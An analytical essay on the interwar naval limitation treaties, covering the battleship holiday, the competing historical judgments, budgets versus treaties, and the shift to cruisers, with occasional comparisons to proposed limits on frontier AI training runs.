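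The late switch left the *North Carolina* with guns more powerful than its armour could resist. Naval Historical Center's *North Carolina Class (BB-55 & BB-56)* notes that the armour was still designed for 14-inch shells. Naval architects measured protection by a ship's immune zone, the band of distances at which enemy shells would penetrate neither its sides nor its decks. At shorter range a shell hits hard enough to pierce the side, and at longer range it falls steeply enough to pierce the deck. Navypedia's figures put the zone at 10 to 15.4 nautical miles against 14-inch shells and 11.6 to 13 against 16-inch shells, about a quarter of the width, although the magazines were somewhat better protected. Thicker armour would have required a complete redesign of the hull.

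### Limits for every type of ship

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed on 25 March 1936 and reproduced by NavWeaps, set limits for all the main types of warship and was to last until the end of 1942.

| | 1922 treaty | 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship, largest | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch after Japan's refusal) |
| Capital ship, smallest | over 10,000 tons or guns above 8 inches | 17,500 tons, 10-inch guns, until 1943 |
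| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns, with exceptions | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
| Submarine | no separate limit | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The treaty set a minimum size for battleships to protect its limit on cruisers. Without the minimum, a navy could have built a 12,000-ton ship with 9-inch guns, called it a small battleship and used it to hunt other countries' cruisers. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons in July 1937 that the rule created a "zone of non-construction" between 8,000 and 17,500 tons (Hansard (1937)). The British had first suggested a minimum of about 20,000 tons.

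The ban on large cruisers was a building holiday, as Davis noticed at the time, because it set the number of new ones at zero in a treaty that otherwise did not limit numbers. The British plan made the ban six years long because a navy could wait out a three-year ban by delaying all its cruisers and then building large ones. Few navies could go six years without new cruisers, so most would have to build the smaller type and would become committed to it.

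### Why Britain preferred limits without totals

Britain had argued since at least 1934 that limits on individual ships were better than no agreement. Davis and Admiral William Standley, the head of the US Navy, came to accept this during the preliminary talks that year, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. But their government would not let them pursue it.

This kind of treaty also suited the fleet that Britain wanted. It needed many cruisers because its trade routes spanned the world, but the 1930 treaty had limited it to fifty. Earl Stanhope, who presented the new treaty to the House of Lords, said he had never met a naval officer who thought fifty was enough. Chatfield told the Americans that Britain would build 25 or more in five or six years, and Davis's delegation calculated that the total could reach at least 70. Chatfield's main concern was that larger foreign ships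 might outmatch British cruisers one for one. Limiting size but not numbers let Britain build as many small cruisers as it could afford while other signatories agreed not to build bigger ones.

The same reasoning applied to battleships. The navy with the largest fleet has the most to lose from a new type that makes old ships obsolete. *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (Maiolo, 2014) describes the Admiralty as working to hamper the rise of other naval powers, and a cap on size is an inexpensive way to do so. The Admiralty's priorities were clearest in April 1938, when the signatories met to discuss going beyond 35,000 tons. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that British officials insisted any reasonable upper limit, even a high one, was better than none.

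The treaty did not limit how many ships a country could build. A British schedule approved in January 1936, two months before the signing, projected ten new battleships by 1940–41, according to Navy General Board. The treaty also did not bind Japan or Italy, which had not signed it. Cooper told the Commons in 1937 that Japan was probably building 16-inch guns and that he had no information about anything larger.

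A. V. Alexander, replying for the Labour opposition, called the treaty "mostly paper". He pointed out that Britain had spent about £55 million a year on its navy between 1923 and 1934, under treaties that limited numbers, and was now spending £105 million. The combined naval spending of the six leading powers had risen from £191 million to £354 million in three years. By these figures, the new limits did little to restrain spending, but that does not mean Britain gave up the fleet totals needlessly. Totals required the consent of Japan, France and Italy, and all three had refused.

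## Three views of what the treaties achieved

People have been arguing about naval limits since 1922, and A. V. Alexander joined them when he called the 1936 treaty "mostly paper". Their judgments have tended to follow the politics of the day, as the historian Ernest May shows in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). In the 1920s commentators took Hughes's offer as proof that boldness could bring disarmament, and they criticized later negotiators for lacking his courage. In the 1930s, once the powers were building warships again, commentators cited the same conference as an example of wishful thinking.

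Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history of the conference in 1940, supported both readings. They thought it had prevented an arms race but had relied too much on hope, which the democracies were slow to give up. Cold War writers then cited the treaties in their disputes about nuclear weapons. Sceptics used them as evidence that any international control needed strict enforcement. The political scientist Hedley Bull pointed out that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and warned that limits on intercontinental nuclear weapons could have similar side effects.

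Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute history says most historians now accept that the treaties improved relations between governments and reduced defence spending. He says they also accept that naval officers went on competing, and that the system depended on the international climate, which was friendly in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. Historians disagree about how much weight each of these facts deserves. Some judge the treaties by the naval race that stopped in 1922, some judge them by the war that began in 1941, and others doubt that the treaties had much to do with either.

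### The pause worked

Hughes made the case for success when he presented the final text in February 1922. He said the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race" and left the great naval powers as secure as before. *Peace and naval disarmament* (2014) reports that the eight largest navies in the First World War had commissioned 128 capital ships since the *Dreadnought*, and that 116 of them were still afloat when the fighting ended. The treaty allowed the five remaining naval powers 63 capital ships.

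His claim about security rests on the main use of a battle fleet, which was to fight or deter another battle fleet. The number of battleships a navy needed therefore depended on how many its opponent had. Suppose one navy has ten ships and the other six, and each plans to double its fleet. If both cancel their plans, the ratio between them is the same as if both had built, and both save the money. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Winston Churchill, then a British minister, told the American ambassador that his hat was off and as high in the air as he could throw it.

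The fullest defence of the treaties is Hall (1982), *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, an Oxford thesis based on British and American archives. Hall counts the Washington treaty as real disarmament because the governments set the limit on capital ships well below what they already had and then stopped building. The London treaty of 1930 only limited growth, but he thinks that was useful too, because Britain and the United States had been on the brink of a race in cruisers.

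Hall then argues that the Western navies lost very little by not building battleships. He regards the battleship as already obsolete between the wars. It could survive only with heavy anti-aircraft armament, room to manoeuvre and a screen of aircraft and smaller ships, a combination that was expensive and seldom available. Japanese aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* in December 1941. On this account, the holiday saved money and pushed the navies towards weapons that gave better value.

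He also thinks the limits slowed technical change. Capital ships, cruisers and submarines launched in 1937 were not radically different from those completed fifteen years earlier, and he finds no other peacetime period of that length in the previous century when this was true. He suggests that designers who could not compete on size may have paid more attention to radar and sonar, which helped the Allies more than the Axis.

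Hall's largest claim is that the treaties allowed naval supremacy to pass peacefully from Britain to the United States, even though hardly anyone had intended that result. They also let Britain call its retreat "parity". Britain could not have won a building race against a country with so much more industry, and it depended on that country as its largest trading partner, its creditor and its reserve of industrial strength in a major war. A race would have ended in American superiority anyway, after Britain had spent money it did not have and made an enemy of the United States.

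He says that the treaties did not end naval rivalry and that Japan evaded them, and he calls the 5:3 ratio a disastrous mistake because it offended Japan while leaving it dominant in its own waters. But he does not think the limits crippled the Allies. The 1930 treaty contained an escalator clause, which let a party exceed a limit, after giving notice, if another state's building threatened it. In his account, Britain and the United States could therefore exceed the limits on smaller ships once they wanted to.

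John Jordan, a naval historian who studied the ships themselves in *Warships After Washington*, does not think the treaty was a disaster for any of the five countries. According to Nofi's summary in *Book Review*, Jordan argues that most of the ships the governments scrapped were either obsolete ones built before the First World War or ones built during it that took no account of its lessons. The United States did lose ground to Japan in the 1920s, he argues, but only because it chose to save money by staying below its treaty limits while Japan built up to its own.

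Some of the strongest support comes from Japan, the country whose navy complained most. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō told colleagues that Japan would gain by tying Britain and the United States to a ratio because it was so much weaker than they were. Japanese historians came to much the same conclusion after 1945. Dingman finds it implicit in a seven-volume history of the road to the Pacific War, published in Tokyo in 1962 and 1963. While the treaties lasted, Japan prospered and grew stronger relative to its rivals. It might have continued to do so, and perhaps avoided the war, if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals.

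Hall and Jordan's reasoning about ships applies fairly easily to AI. Someone who accepts it would expect a moratorium on frontier training runs to save developers a great deal of money and leave their relative positions much the same, if all the leading developers stopped together.

### The limits tied the wrong hands

American naval officers began attacking the treaty almost as soon as the governments signed it. Captain Dudley Knox published *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* in 1922, and Dingman cites it for the case that retired officers made in public. They objected above all to the freeze on Pacific bases, which they believed left the navy unable to protect the Philippines or defeat Japan.

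The officers' complaint rested on the principle that a country should fit its forces to the threats it faces. They held that a fixed total chosen for financial and political reasons ignores those threats. Arthur Balfour, who had accepted the ratio for Britain, partly agreed. He admitted at Washington that 5:3 was a practical rule that was easy to apply, and that an exact calculation of each country's needs would have shown that it disadvantaged Britain most. Britain had to guard an empire in every ocean with the same tonnage that the United States could concentrate against Japan.

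The war seemed to prove the critics right. Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the US Navy in the Second World War, called disarmament a delusion. In a one-volume version published in 1963, he argued that it had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and that Americans had suffered terrible losses in lives and money taking them back. He thought the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval treaty.

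The British historian Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He thought Britain should have built more ships and kept its alliance with Japan, which it gave up at Washington. John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College who co-edited the 1994 volume with Erik Goldstein, reports this view but questions whether a dozen new capital ships and a Japanese alliance would have made Britain safer from the United States.

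*Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) presents the most careful modern version of the argument. Matthew Costlow works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and formerly worked on nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon. One of his two charges against the treaties is that they moved the competition instead of ending it. Navies that could not build battleships turned to the types of ship that the 1922 treaty left unlimited in number, and Japan designed heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. A government that signs a limit on one weapon should therefore consider who is likely to win the competition in others.

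Costlow also argues that the treaties discouraged countries from building even what the text allowed. After one agreement, politicians expect another. British ministers hoping for further reductions had little patience with an Admiralty that wanted more carriers and aircraft. Members of Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. American leaders also tended to believe that building more ships would provoke Japan to do the same, so they sometimes stayed below their treaty limits. Japan did not hold back in return, and Costlow quotes a historian who thinks American restraint may even have tempted the Japanese navy to try an unrestricted race.

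Costlow's argument ends with the outbreak of war. By 1941 the United States was rearming fast, and Japanese leaders could see that their advantage would not last. A government document of that September warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan might then have to surrender without fighting. Costlow concludes that the treaty gave Japan an opportunity to attack, which slow rearmament then prolonged. He says the treaty did a lot to create the conditions for war, but not that it directly caused it.

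This argument works even if nobody cheats. Japan could gain by building everything the rules allowed while the United States built less. Cheating would increase that gain. Hall, who is not hostile to the treaties, concedes that after 1931 the limits restrained the Western powers more than they restrained Japan.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, draws a lesson for AI from the treaties in *AI Dialogue with China*, published in 2026 before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. It favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but opposes any binding limit because, it argues, a party that honours a limit falls behind one that does not. It also sees nothing in AI that inspectors could measure as they measured a ship's tonnage. The institute dates Japan's withdrawal and unrestricted construction to 1934, but Japan only gave notice that year and remained bound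 by the limits until the end of 1936.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reach a similar conclusion from different history, mainly German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They argue that American law would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, they argue, slowing everyone else down would also help it catch up. They add that AI, as a general-purpose technology, cannot sensibly be counted and capped like a weapon, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email or a protein design with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing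 this last argument. They want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

### The treaties recorded a political settlement

Churchill dismissed the cruiser quarrel of 1927. He argued that common sense and the state of each country's economy really limited navies, and that treaty limits were welcome but not necessary. If he was right, the failure at Geneva mattered little, because governments would not enter a naval race they could not afford.

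Costlow's first lesson, a general version of the same idea, is that governments decide at home how much they want to spend on weapons, and an arms treaty then gives those decisions an international form. In 1919 the British cabinet had told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In the United States, Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy a strong peace movement. Katō had designed the eight-eight fleet, but when he heard of the American invitation he said that Japan had no chance of building it and that he would like an opportunity to scrap it. Bruce Berkowitz goes further in *Calculated Risks*, a study of arms control, and suggests that the treaty may have been irrelevant, since domestic politics had already ruled out heavy spending on battleships.

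Costlow argues that the treaty only endorsed what governments had already decided, but also that it weakened the American and British navies. Despite the apparent contradiction, these claims can both be true if they apply to different periods. In 1922 the politicians wanted to spend less, and the treaty suited them. By the 1930s their reasons for saving had weakened, but the treaty had accustomed them to expecting further limits, and they were slow to change.

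Maurer also emphasizes politics but rejects Berkowitz's conclusion, calling the treaty far from irrelevant in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's volume. Two British attempts to reach a naval agreement with the United States had failed in 1919, and Lloyd George, the British prime minister, stayed away from Washington partly because he expected another failure. Most officials assumed that any agreement would let the Americans finish the ships of their 1916 programme. Britain was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships in that case, and Japan would have built a reduced programme of its own. Maurer compares this likely result to the nuclear agreements of the 1970s, which allowed both superpowers to deploy many new weapons. He thinks financial pressure made some agreement likely, but that an agreement to stop building required Hughes's skill.

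According to Maurer and Maurer, the settlement depended on voters and politicians who wanted to save money and on foreign governments' fear of American industry. Both supports weakened after 1930. The Depression turned Americans inward, and they lost interest in upholding the order they had helped create. Katō's successors still knew how much the United States could build, but they no longer believed its leaders had the will to build it, so they thought they could win a race and had no reason to stay in the treaty.

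Japan was also losing the leaders who had made the bargain. John Maurer, who calls the Washington conference "but a truce" in his essay for The National Interest, ends his account of Japan with Takahashi Korekiyo. As prime minister in 1922, Takahashi had told the Diet that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and keep a little for the future. As finance minister in the 1930s, he still resisted the armed services' demands for money. Rebel soldiers shot him in his bed in February 1936, six weeks after Japan walked out of the London conference.

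Others have looked for general rules in the treaties. Hall compares all the conferences and finds that negotiators succeeded only where the parties had no serious quarrel with each other and no threatening neighbour outside the agreement. That was true of the five powers in 1922, but not of France and Italy in 1930 or of Japan and the Western powers in 1935. May mentions Kaufman (1990), *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, among the works in which political scientists used the conference to warn governments not to sign limits that their own public would not keep supporting, and not to assume that public opinion would restrain a rival state in the same way.

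The Maurers think rivals negotiate seriously only when they fear American power, so they include AI among the capabilities that the United States should improve before it can hope for arms control with China and Russia. On this view, a moratorium on training runs would last only while each government involved still wanted one.

### Settling the quarrel along with the ships

The Washington conference produced political agreements as well as a naval treaty. Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902, and Americans suspected the two countries of working together against them. The Four-Power Treaty replaced that alliance with a promise by Britain, Japan, the United States and France to consult each other in a crisis. Under the Nine-Power Treaty, the governments with interests in China promised to respect its territory and keep its trade open to all. These agreements dealt with the disputes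 that might have led to a naval war in the Pacific.

The political scientist Emily Goldman builds her argument in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) on this combination. She distinguishes two strategies of arms control. In one, governments negotiate limits on weapons together with a settlement of the political conflict behind them. In the other, they negotiate only technical limits. She thinks Cold War theorists had too narrow an idea of what arms control could do because they focused so heavily on the superpowers and nuclear technology.

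Goldman agrees with Churchill and Costlow that politics matters more than tonnage, but she gives negotiators a larger role. For Costlow, a treaty reflects existing relations. Goldman argues that negotiating can help change those relations, because governments bargaining over fleets can also bargain over why they want them. By her distinction, the 1936 treaty is a clear case of the narrower strategy, because it capped the size of ships without settling any political disputes.

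Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, nine years after it had promised to respect China's territory. This is a difficulty for Goldman's view, since it shows that a political settlement can fail just as a tonnage limit can. But her view leads to different advice about AI. Dodge and Hochberg trace the AI race to the opposed aims of the United States and China for the world order, and take this as a reason not to negotiate. Someone who follows Goldman would answer that negotiations should cover those aims, and that a limit on training runs agreed without discussing them would probably not last.

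### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk a country should run to avoid a race, but most depend on facts about the interwar years.

The first question is what stopped the building. Hall credits the treaties with the savings, and Morison blames them for the ships the navy lacked in 1941. Both judgments assume that the treaties made a difference. If Churchill and Berkowitz are right that governments would have stopped anyway, the treaties deserve less credit and less blame.

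Everyone accepts that some of the competition moved from battleships into other ships, but it also matters how much moved and how useful those ships turned out to be. Hall counts the shift of money from battleships to aircraft carriers as a gain, whereas Costlow worries about who was ahead in the new contest.

Cheating matters most to those who think the limits helped dishonest countries. Their case is strong if Japan gained a real military advantage by breaking the rules and its rivals failed to notice. It is much weaker if Japan's ships were only slightly over the weight limits, or if other navies noticed and chose not to respond.

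Hall and Costlow also disagree about the treaties' exit terms. The two years' notice required for withdrawal gave Britain and the United States time to prepare, and the escalator clauses let them respond even earlier. Hall thinks this was enough, but Costlow thinks politicians had learned from the treaties not to use the time.

A pause may also destroy the ability to start again. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy in 1921, warned that idle shipyards would leave Britain unable to build modern battleships when the holiday ended. If he was right, Hughes's reasoning about security is incomplete, because two fleets can stay in proportion while one country loses the skilled workers and factories it will later need.

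Finally, the naval record is useful for AI only if training runs share the features that made battleships possible to limit. Hall thought the negotiators of 1922 were lucky to be dealing with warships. These were slow to build, hard to hide, easy to measure and hard to make out of merchant ships, and only a few countries had large fleets of them. Aircraft had none of these advantages, and the governments that tried to limit them at Geneva in the early 1930s failed. R Street, Dodge and Hochberg all believe that AI is much more like aircraft.

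## Whether the treaties or tight budgets stopped battleship building

If Churchill and Berkowitz were right that governments would have stopped building battleships anyway, the naval powers neither gave up nor gained anything by agreeing to the holiday.

### Eight keels in fifteen years

From 1922 to 1936 the five signatories laid down eight capital ships between them. Britain started the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* in December 1922, which the Washington treaty allowed as an exception. France started four and Italy two, all after Germany had begun building large armoured ships again. The United States and Japan started none until October and November 1937, respectively.

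| | Capital ships cancelled in 1922 | Laid down 1922–31 | Laid down 1932–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 under construction | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 4 on order | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 6 started or ready to start, 8 planned | 0 | 0 |
| France | no active programme | 0 | 4 |
| Italy | no active programme | 0 | 2 |

The three largest navies therefore cancelled 31 ships and began two. The American and Japanese cancellations include hulls that were converted into aircraft carriers. Britain also dropped four battleships it had planned but not ordered.

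Capital-ship building did pause during the holiday, though Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), calls the holiday a fiction because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. The number of capital ships built cannot show why the three governments stopped, because it would be the same if they had all run out of money.

### Spending before and after 1922

| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
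|---|---|---|
| Britain, whole navy | £154.1m (1919), £76.0m (1921) | £57.5m (1922), £55.7m (1924) |
| Britain, new ships | £5.0m (1921) | £3.7m (1922), £11.2m (1927) |
| Japan, new ships | 273.3m yen (1921–22) | 116.3m yen (1923–24), 88.0m yen (1924–25) |
| United States, whole navy | about $650m (1920–21) | $322.1m (1924–25, estimate) |

The British totals in Hansard's *Royal Navy Expenditure* give Churchill some support. Annual spending fell by £100 million between 1919 and 1923, but £78 million of that drop had come by 1921, mostly because the war was over. Naval spending then fell another 24 per cent in the first year of the treaty. That was not much larger than the 19 per cent cut the Treasury had demanded across the government in May 1921, when it told all departments that ordinary spending must fall from £603 million to £490 million the following year.

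Britain mainly saved money it had not yet spent. Its £75 million programme of eight capital ships would have cost £15 million a year over five years. According to Hansard's *New Construction British Empire and Japan*, Britain never spent that much on all its new warships in any year from 1921 to 1931. But its spending on new ships tripled between 1922 and 1927, as the yards worked on two battleships and a series of cruisers, so the Treasury was evidently willing to pay for some warships.

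In Japan, by contrast, votes for new ships were still rising when the conference met, from 232 million yen in 1920–21 to 273 million the year after. They then fell by two thirds in three years and stayed near 88 million yen for the rest of the decade. The earthquake that wrecked Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923 also strained the budget, but Japan had already cut the vote for 1923–24 to about half the previous year's. Yet on his voyage home in March 1922, Katō Tomosaburō had told a Japanese newspaper by wireless that people were wrong to expect a great financial saving, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Holiday*.

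The American estimate for 1924–25, from Hansard's *Expenditure International Comparison*, is about half what the navy had spent four years earlier. Some of that drop still came from winding down after the war, and the totals do not separate this from the savings on cancelled ships.

### Why building might have shrunk anyway

In August 1919 the British cabinet issued what became known as the Ten Year Rule, an instruction to plan for ten years without a great war. Ministers kept renewing it, made it a standing assumption in 1928 and dropped it only in 1932. Costlow treats it as the basis for severe cuts to British shipbuilding and naval manpower. Tight budgets also led the Admiralty in 1920–21 to lower its aim from matching the next two navies combined to equalling the strongest other navy.

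American voters were in a similar mood, and in the 1920 election they rejected Woodrow Wilson's programme, which included a plan to add more than 50 first-line vessels to the fleet, according to the U.S. Navy. Senator William Borah then tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds. The historian Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, reports that members of the Harding administration seriously doubted Congress would pay to finish the ships already under construction, let alone build the smaller vessels a larger battle fleet would need.

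Congress remained reluctant to fund warships after the Washington treaty. In the mid-1920s it authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two. Time reported that when Coolidge's navy secretary proposed a five-year programme costing $725 million, he left out four battleships priced at about $148 million. The treaty's tables would have let the United States start four battleships in 1931 and 1932. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, not the London treaty, had prevented the building of warships in the years that followed. He was defending a treaty he had negotiated, but the navy did stay below its limits, which is good evidence for his claim about cruisers and destroyers. It is weaker evidence about battleships, because the treaty allowed no new ones.

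Japan had the most obvious financial problem. By 1921 the navy took nearly 32 per cent of the national budget, according to Stanford University Press' *Making Waves*. An American commentary, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), put the navy's share at almost half of national revenue, but that figure is probably for the armed forces as a whole. Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reports that the budget passed that March gave half the revenue to armaments of all kinds. The Diet attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it so hard to make a living.

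William Bridgeman told the House of Commons that the navy's share had fallen to about 15 per cent by 1924–25 (Hansard (1925)). He put the British figure at 7 per cent, but another member objected that interest on Britain's war debt made the comparison misleading.

In February 1919, Katō admitted to a budget subcommittee of the Diet that Japan could not compete with the United States, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. Two years later he spoke of wanting to scrap the eight-eight fleet. Before the conference, his navy also considered smaller versions of the plan, with eight battleships and either six or four battlecruisers.

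France and Italy provide more evidence for Churchill's side. Both had the right to start battleships in 1927 and 1929, but neither started one until the 1930s.

### The ship that Congress had nearly paid for

The American battleship *Washington* was about 76 per cent complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed. The yard at Camden, New Jersey, had launched it the previous September, and its underwater protection was already in place.

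In November 1924 the navy towed the hull out to sea and used it for weapons tests. Two torpedoes and three one-ton bombs that exploded close by left it leaning only three degrees. Another 400 pounds of TNT, set off on board, did not sink it. The testers then dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on it from 4,000 feet, and only one went through. The battleships *New York* and *Texas* finally sank it with gunfire. The navy concluded that its battleships needed thicker decks and a third layer in their bottoms.

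The treaty decided which survived of the *Washington* and its two unfinished sisters, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*. All three had the same design and depended on the same Congress. The bargain over the *Mutsu* allowed the United States to keep the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and Congress paid to complete them, although the *West Virginia* had been laid down ten months after the *Washington*. A government that only wanted to save money would have cancelled ships that had barely been started, and would have had little reason to abandon the *Washington* after paying for most of it.

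This comparison shows only that Congress would pay for two nearly finished battleships when it knew it would not be asked for any more. Congress might not have paid for the other twelve ships, some of which were only about 4 per cent complete.

### Stopping alone had already failed

Britain had tried a pause without a treaty. At the end of the war it cancelled three sister ships of the *Hood* and started no others. John Maurer explains in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer that Lloyd George hoped the Americans would slow down in return. Lord Grey, the British ambassador in Washington in late 1919, also recommended modest naval budgets, expecting the United States to follow. But the United States continued its 1916 programme, and Japan expanded its own.

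In the winter of 1920–21 Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided to compete. Neither the Ten Year Rule, adopted two years earlier, nor the Treasury's demand for cuts five months earlier stopped it from ordering the four battlecruisers in October 1921. Once Britain had committed to a fleet equal to the strongest, the number of battleships it needed depended on what the Americans built, however little money the Treasury had.

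Before the conference, Churchill had written that the naval position towards Japan and America was "rapidly becoming very serious" and had wanted about four capital ships a year for four or five years, or 16 to 20 in all. He called treaty limits welcome but unnecessary in 1927, when he was in charge of the Treasury. That view was easier to hold by then because the limits had ended the battleship race five years earlier.

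Katō said he wanted to scrap the eight-eight fleet when given a chance, by which he meant the American invitation. He had known since at least 1919 that Japan could not keep up, yet the Diet approved the full plan in 1920 and spending on new ships kept rising. During the conference he asked senior naval officers in Tokyo, the ones who best knew the state of Japan's finances, whether he could accept a fleet less than 70 per cent the size of the American one. Costlow quotes their reply that, if the talks failed, a building race "far keener than at present" would inevitably follow, and that Japan could not match the United States in numbers.

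If the Washington conference had failed, Congress might have been more willing to pay for warships. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge dined with Harding in October 1921 and wrote in his diary that the president felt very strongly about having the six American battlecruisers built. Lodge did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the American offer, but thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding told Hughes and the navy secretary that the proposal had to be honest enough for Congress to support the administration if another power turned it down. Maurer concludes that the offer was partly meant to win support at home for more building if the talks failed.

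A serious problem with Berkowitz's argument is that he assumes Congress would have stayed as stingy as it was in 1921. The same Congress might have voted differently if Britain and Japan had rejected a generous offer.

### Slower building without a treaty

Tight budgets would probably have slowed all three programmes even without the treaties. Japan could hardly have kept giving its navy a third of the budget, and its admirals were already considering smaller plans. Britain would have built fewer ships than Churchill wanted. Congress would probably have paid to finish the *Washington* and its sisters, which Maurer thinks could have been ready within about 18 months. It might have cancelled or delayed many of the other ships.

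Even if tight budgets had slowed building, the three navies would still have been racing each other. Maurer estimates that, if funds allowed, five more American battleships and two battlecruisers would have been over half finished by late 1922. Two Japanese battleships were due for completion that year. Each additional month of work would have made the ships harder to give up, as the argument over the *Mutsu* had shown. Buckley roughly estimates that if all three countries had completed their programmes, the American, British and Japanese fleets would have stood at 10:11:9 in capital-ship tonnage by 1928, so if the United States had stopped alone, it would have fallen behind both.

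Budget records from before the American invitation of 1921 would show how much slowing to expect without a treaty. In London, the useful records would be the Treasury's forecasts for the four battlecruisers and any cabinet decision on whether to fund them to completion. In Washington, they would be the congressional committees' drafts of the next naval budget and any counts of how members meant to vote on it. The Japanese finance ministry's yearly schedule for the eight-eight fleet would matter most, especially if the ministry had also priced the smaller plans. If these records show that money for capital ships was already falling before anyone expected an agreement, Berkowitz is right that building would have slowed without one, though not necessarily that it would have stopped.

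### Fifteen years at zero

It is much less likely that tight budgets would have held all three navies to the same complete pause until 1937. Each government would have had to choose each year to build no battleships, while trusting the other two to do the same.

The two voluntary pauses on record were much shorter than the treaty holiday. Britain's lasted less than three years after the First World War and ended because the Americans and Japanese kept building. France and Italy left their treaty rights to build unused for about five years, until France responded to Germany's new ships and Italy responded to France's. These are only two cases, but in both, countries short of money resumed building in response to their rivals.

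The three countries were also not all poor at the same time. The United States was rich throughout the 1920s, and Time calculated that two years of tobacco taxes would have covered Coolidge's five-year programme. A lack of will held back American building, and a foreign programme could have changed that quickly. In the 1930s governments also began to see spending on warships as a way out of the Depression. In 1934 Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships, according to Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States still laid down no battleship until the treaty limits on starting them had expired. By the mid-1930s, the treaty was doing more than the budget to prevent new American battleships.

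The treaties' effect is hardest to judge for the extension agreed in 1930, because Britain and America were entering a slump and Coolidge's navy secretary had already left battleships out of his plan. The best evidence would be the British and American navies' draft budgets for the replacements due in 1931. If finance ministers had struck those ships out before the London conference met, the treaty mainly reassured each government that the others would wait too. For the original ten years, historians would need the plans each government made in case the Washington conference failed, especially what Harding meant to ask Congress for and how many ships Britain and Japan would have built in response.

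## How competition moved to cruisers, carriers and refits

The treaties stopped most battleship building, but the navies still had designers, shipyards and some money. They could build as many cruisers as they liked, rebuild the battleships they had kept, and finish a few of the cancelled hulls as aircraft carriers. All the leading navies did at least one of these things, so the claim that competition moved elsewhere is partly true. It is harder to judge how much military power moved with it.

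### Why cruiser numbers stayed free

A dispute over submarines defeated Hughes's plan to limit every type of warship. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that the French insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. The British replied that they could not then limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. The United States might have changed French minds by guaranteeing France's security, but it refused. According to Naval Gazing, Britain also believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have. In December 1921 Hughes settled for limiting each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

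The ceiling was based on Britain's *Hawkins* class, which displaced 9,750 tons, carried 7.5-inch guns and was designed for long searches after German raiders. These ships were unusually large. A normal cruiser of the time displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American cruisers usually had 6-inch guns. A limit just above the *Hawkins* therefore let navies build cruisers larger than almost all existing ones. Because cruiser numbers were unlimited, building small ones did not entitle a navy to more of them, and a small cruiser might one day have to fight a large one.

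The naval historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by Costlow, held that the Washington conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. This seems right for Britain, where Admiral Beatty told the cabinet in 1927 that the conference had forced the large cruiser on the Royal Navy. It is less convincing for the United States, where a rear admiral had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons in 1920, before the conference was called. American officers had admired the *Hawkins* during the war. The US Navy also had few bases in the Pacific and wanted a ship that could steam 10,000 miles and reach 35 knots.

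The choice of gun was less obvious. A 6-inch shell weighed about 100 pounds, so a sailor could load it by hand, while an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and had to be loaded by machinery, which was slower. Studies for the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on the design of the American fleet, found that the larger gun would score fewer hits but fire a greater total weight of shells. The board chose the 8-inch gun, and Fanning suspects it did so because the gun was bigger.

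Even a 10,000-ton cruiser could not combine high speed, long range, heavy guns and good armour, so designers mostly gave up armour. In February 1926 the British admiral in charge of ship construction complained that his new cruisers had too many guns and too little protection, especially around the magazines. British engineers were also struggling to make the 8-inch gun fire quickly.

### Fifty cruisers in nine years

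From 1922 to 1930 the five signatories laid down 50 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. Of these, 44 were treaty cruisers in the strict sense, built up to the 10,000-ton limit.

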